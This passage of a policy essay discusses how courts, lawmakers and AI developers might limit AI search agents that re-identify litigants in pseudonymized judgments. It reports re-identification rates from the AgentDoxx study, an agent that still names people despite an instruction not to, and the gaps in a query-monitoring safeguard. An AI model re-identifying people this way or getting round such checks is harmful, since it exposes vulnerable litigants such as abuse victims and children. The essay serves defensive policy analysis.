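Running the test on a commercial model means giving a company a judgment that the public hasn't seen. The outcome may affect a share price, or the parties may not yet know who won. If the attack succeeds, the company's logs will contain the litigant's name next to the facts of her case. The search provider can also learn what the case is about from the agent's queries, such as "horse surgeon Tarnbridge contract dispute", even if it never receives the judgment.

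A court can reduce these risks by sending only the masked version and comparing the agent's answer with the real name on its own computer. It can also run the test after the parties have received the judgment but before putting it online, which delays publication by a few days but avoids leaking the result before the parties know it.

A court could also run an open-weight model on its own computers. Such models did well in *AgentDoxx*, but they still sent their searches to an outside service. The court could buy a newspaper archive and search that instead. This would make the test more private but less realistic, because the archive would not include staff pages and blogs.

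### Hiding a fact everywhere, or never writing it down

Testing one judgment before publication may miss what a reader can learn by comparing it with others in the same dispute. Deuber and colleagues want courts of first instance to mask details to the same standard as the courts above them, under nationwide guidelines. A list of masked details could travel with the case file, so that the appeal court and the press office leave out the same town, for example. This would take little work, but independent courts would have to agree to it. A court that considers the town important to its reasoning may refuse to leave it out.

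The researchers would extend the principle to newspapers, their students' most common source. Section 8 of the German Press Code already requires any necessary anonymization to be effective, and the researchers want journalists to mask the same details as the court. This would be difficult for a reporter who heard the name in open court, and impossible if the article came out before the judgment.

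A judge can also leave identifying facts out of the first draft. Deuber and colleagues recommend using roles like "the claimant" instead of names wherever readers can still tell the people apart, because staff and software then have no names to overlook. Likewise, if a dismissal case depends only on the length of notice, the judgment need not mention that the claimant is a vet. Omitting her occupation defeats any attack that relies on it, including attacks with future tools.

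But the judge has to decide early which facts matter, and an appeal court may disagree. The judge could put facts of doubtful relevance in a separate annex for the parties and the higher courts.

### Delaying, withholding and checking again

If a test identifies a party through a fact that the ruling needs, such as the vet being the region's only horse surgeon, the court could delay publication. This might help a child whose classmates will have left school in a few years, or a woman who is about to move away from a violent husband. Delay would do little against a search agent, because newspaper archives keep old articles. It also means that lawyers can't use the ruling until it is published.

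Withholding a judgment protects the litigant from everyone who would have learned about her from it. In the Bavarian example, withholding every decision the court's agent had solved would remove 1,250 of 50,000. However, agents mostly solve cases that somebody has written about, so these would include many that the public particularly wants to read. Deuber and colleagues suggest that courts might accept the risk of re-identification for prominent people, who may be entitled to less protection.

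Old judgments need testing too, because one that passed a test in 2025 could easily fail one now. On the 143 interviews that *AgentDoxx* used to test defences, GPT-4.1 Mini, from April 2025, named 42% of the people with web search. GPT-5.6 Terra, from July 2026, named 95% at its highest reasoning setting. The comparison exaggerates the progress, since GPT-4.1 Mini was not a top model even in 2025.

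Courts could borrow from Quebec's rules for organizations that anonymize data. Torys' *Nouveau règlement sur l'anonymisation des renseignements personnels* (2024) explains that the risk analysis must consider what other information is reasonably available, particularly on the internet. Organizations must also keep a register of their first and later analyses, as Mondaq's *Anonymization of personal information under Quebec law* notes. A court could similarly record when it last tested a judgment for re-identification and which language model it used, starting with family and criminal cases.

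When a court corrects an old judgment to make it harder to identify someone, anyone who kept the earlier version can compare the two and see which detail the court considered identifying. The court should therefore ask publishers to replace their copies at the same time, but it can't replace copies saved on private computers.

### Which attackers do access limits stop?

Canadian courts and legal publishers have long tried to keep judgments out of search engines. *When are public documents too public?* (Lachance and Chisling, 2017) describes this as an attempt to balance access and privacy. Keeping judgments out of search engines protects named litigants fairly well. According to the Federal Court, the man who sued the website Globe24h objected to how easily people could find his labour case, not to its publication.

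An attacker trying to identify someone in a pseudonymized judgment already has the judgment and is looking for a newspaper article or a staff page, which the court can't remove from Google. Keeping judgments out of search results therefore helps only if the missing clue is in another judgment, or if an insider who knows the person's name is looking for the case.

| Measure | Agent using an ordinary search engine | Agent that opens the site directly | Model trained on an earlier copy |
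|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusion from search engines | Rarely finds the judgment | Can usually read it | No effect |
| Login | Rarely finds the judgment | Needs a user's account | No effect |
| Licences for bulk copying | No effect | Can still read single judgments | No effect |
| Research-only access | Can't find the judgment | Can't read it | No effect |

Site operators usually ask search engines to stay away through a short text file, which a program can ignore. A login is harder to get around and lets the site count how many judgments each user opens. If each account can open 50 judgments a day, copying 100,000 from one account takes 2,000 days, or more than five years. Someone with 100 accounts needs only 20 days, and the limit doesn't stop someone who wants to read a single judgment, such as a party's ex-husband.

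Copying is also hard to prevent when several sites publish the same decisions. Globe24h's owner, Sebastian Radulescu, acknowledged taking decisions from CanLII, SOQUIJ, and the websites of courts and tribunals.

Bulk licences let a publisher know who has its data and hold them to conditions, but anyone who can't get a licence goes without bulk access. Wallace and Rehaag report that when A2AJ asked SOQUIJ for its database, SOQUIJ replied that bulk access was only for CanLII, Westlaw, Quicklaw and CAIJ. They contrast this with a 2000 ruling in which Quebec's Court of Appeal held that a legal publisher, like everyone else, had the right to the full text of all the province's decisions. CanLII once told a parliamentary committee that several startups had given up on legal products because they couldn't get data.

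Under research-only access, approved researchers would analyse judgments on a closed system and take away only their results. The *AgentDoxx* team is similarly keeping its interviews and answers private while designing a service on which others can run tests. For judgments already online, a closed system would make research harder and protect few people, since copies are in circulation. It makes more sense for decisions that courts have never published, because researchers would see more than they do now.

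None of these measures affects a model that has already been trained on a copy. A court could order Radulescu to clear search engines' caches, but it could not remove a judgment from every downloaded copy of an open-weight model. This may matter less than it seems, because the models tested on Swiss rulings had memorized almost none of the litigants.

### Making re-identification a crime

Section 171 of the UK's *Data Protection Act 2018* (2018) makes it an offence to knowingly or recklessly re-identify de-identified personal data without the consent of the organization that de-identified it. Data counts as de-identified if nobody can attribute it to a particular person "without more", which describes a pseudonymized judgment quite well. Using the re-identified data is generally an offence too. There are defences for preventing crime, for journalism and academic work in the public interest,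 and for testing how well the de-identification works. The only penalty in the Act as enacted is a fine.

There appears to be no public record of a prosecution under section 171. According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the UK regulator most often prosecutes people under section 170, for example employees who look up personal records without a work reason. Section 173 makes it a crime to hide records from a person who has asked for their own data, and the first conviction under it apparently came only in September 2025. Clyde & Co's *Criminal Liability for Obstructing Data Subject Access Requests* (2025) reports that the defendant had to pay a £1,100 fine and £5,440 in costs.

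Quebec's penalties are much higher. Section 91 of the province's private-sector privacy law, in Légis Québec's *Protection of Personal Information in the Private Sector* (1993), covers anyone who identifies or tries to identify a person from anonymized information, or from de-identified information without permission from whoever holds it. Individuals face fines of $5,000 to $100,000. Companies face fines of at least $15,000 and at most the greater of $25 million and 4% of their worldwide turnover. The fines double for a repeat offence.

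Quebec's offence is slightly paradoxical where it covers anonymized information, because under the province's strict definition, a successful attack suggests that the information was never anonymized. The offence also covers attempts, which partly solves this. It could therefore apply to a broker whose agent names the wrong vet, whereas the UK offence requires steps that result in re-identification. It is unclear whether either law applies to published judgments.

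Both laws could deter a data broker or an insurer with local offices and a reputation to lose. They are much less likely to deter a man who uses an agent at home to look into his former wife, because nobody would see him do it. A foreign government has even less to fear. Enforcement across borders can also be slow. Romania's data-protection authority fined Radulescu in October 2014 under ordinary privacy law, but he appealed, and Globe24h was still online in 2016.

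France's 2019 law on what courts must remove from published decisions also makes it a crime to reuse the names of judges and clerks to evaluate, analyse, compare or predict how they work. Violators face up to five years in prison and a fine of EUR 300,000. There is no well-known conviction under this ban. The ban does not protect litigants, and it prevents useful research. For example, anyone who checked whether two named judges treat similar asylum seekers alike would risk prosecution.

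### What AI developers can block

Developers can try to prevent re-identification when they train a model, when it searches and when it answers.

In May 2026, Canada's federal privacy commissioner and three provincial counterparts reported that OpenAI had collected too much personal information without valid consent to train its early ChatGPT models, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Backgrounder*. OpenAI has since retired those models and now uses a filter to mask names, phone numbers and other personal information in training data from public websites and licensed datasets. The federal commissioner considered the complaint conditionally resolved. The British Columbia and Alberta commissioners left it unresolved, because their laws set different requirements for consent.

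The filter should make a model less likely to retain information about a litigant from a news story, but it doesn't prevent the model from finding the same story online. The commissioners, however, list web search among OpenAI's improvements because it lets users check an answer's sources.

*Canada's Privacy Ruling on AI Training Data Sets a Bad Precedent*, from the technology-policy think tank ITIF, objects to the findings. It argues that search engines can already index public information, so regulators should ask whether training a model on it adds any real harm. The Swiss results support this argument for little-known litigants. But some models in *AgentDoxx* could name people without searching, so training can expose people with larger public profiles. Globe24h also showed that making public information easier to find can itself be harmful.

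OpenAI can also block certain details about public figures from appearing in ChatGPT's answers. It promised the commissioners that within six months it would test whether its models refuse to give the names and birth dates of public figures' children and other minor relatives. Of its commitments, this is the most relevant to children in court judgments. But such refusals might not stop someone who pastes in a ruling about "child A" and asks which local man went to prison on the date it mentions.

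In *AgentDoxx*, instructing an agent not to identify anyone worked better when the model did more reasoning. With little reasoning, the instruction reduced the share of people GPT-5 Mini named only from 62% to 58%. With more reasoning, the share fell from 85% to 11%. But Gemini 3.7 Flash still named half of the people despite the instruction, so developers have to test each model and setting.

Search results are harder to filter. *AgentDoxx* had a known website to block, but a developer doesn't know which newspaper articles identify litigants, and a list of those articles would itself reveal the names.

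A developer could instead monitor the agent's searches. Kimi K3 put the right name into a query in nearly 90% of the interviews it solved. If a user pastes in a judgment with masked names and the agent then searches for a name that appears nowhere in the conversation, the system could stop before it answers. This would also block some journalists and lawyers with good reasons to ask. A model that remembers the name could still give it without searching.

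All these controls depend on who runs the model. Kimi K3 is open-weight, so an attacker can run it without any filter. Safeguards in commercial products would still stop some curious neighbours, who are unlikely to set up their own agent. *AgentDoxx* recommends that developers test for re-identification before releasing a model, as they do for other safety risks.

### What secrecy costs

German courts publish only about 2.3% of their decisions on free official portals, mainly because masking by hand is expensive, and stricter privacy standards make it more expensive. If a court had to prove that no future agent could identify anyone, it would be safest to publish nothing.

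Canada publishes far more, but nobody outside the courts can see how much is missing. Practice Source's *Canada's "legal data desert"*, a post about an investigation by *Globe and Mail* journalist Robyn Doolittle, explains that judges decide what to publish and courts send decisions to CanLII voluntarily. Some decisions go to commercial databases, and many never become easily accessible. The post argues that if people can't see all the decisions, they can't tell whether judges treat similar cases alike, so inconsistency "becomes invisible".

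Suppose one judge grants 20% of one type of application and another grants 60% of nearly identical ones. If each decides 100 cases and the court publishes three from each at random, the stricter judge has a 25% chance of appearing at least as generous as the other. If the court published all 200 decisions, the difference would be obvious. Real selections aren't random either, since judges who choose which of their own decisions to publish may leave out the ones they are least proud of.

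Withholding decisions for fear of re-identification can also harm litigants, because a claimant who faces an unusually harsh judge may have no way to show it. The risk varies too much between cases to justify keeping most of them secret. In the Bavarian example, a court that withheld only the decisions in which its own agent re-identified parties would withhold 2.5% of them, while the public currently has no access to roughly 97% of German decisions.
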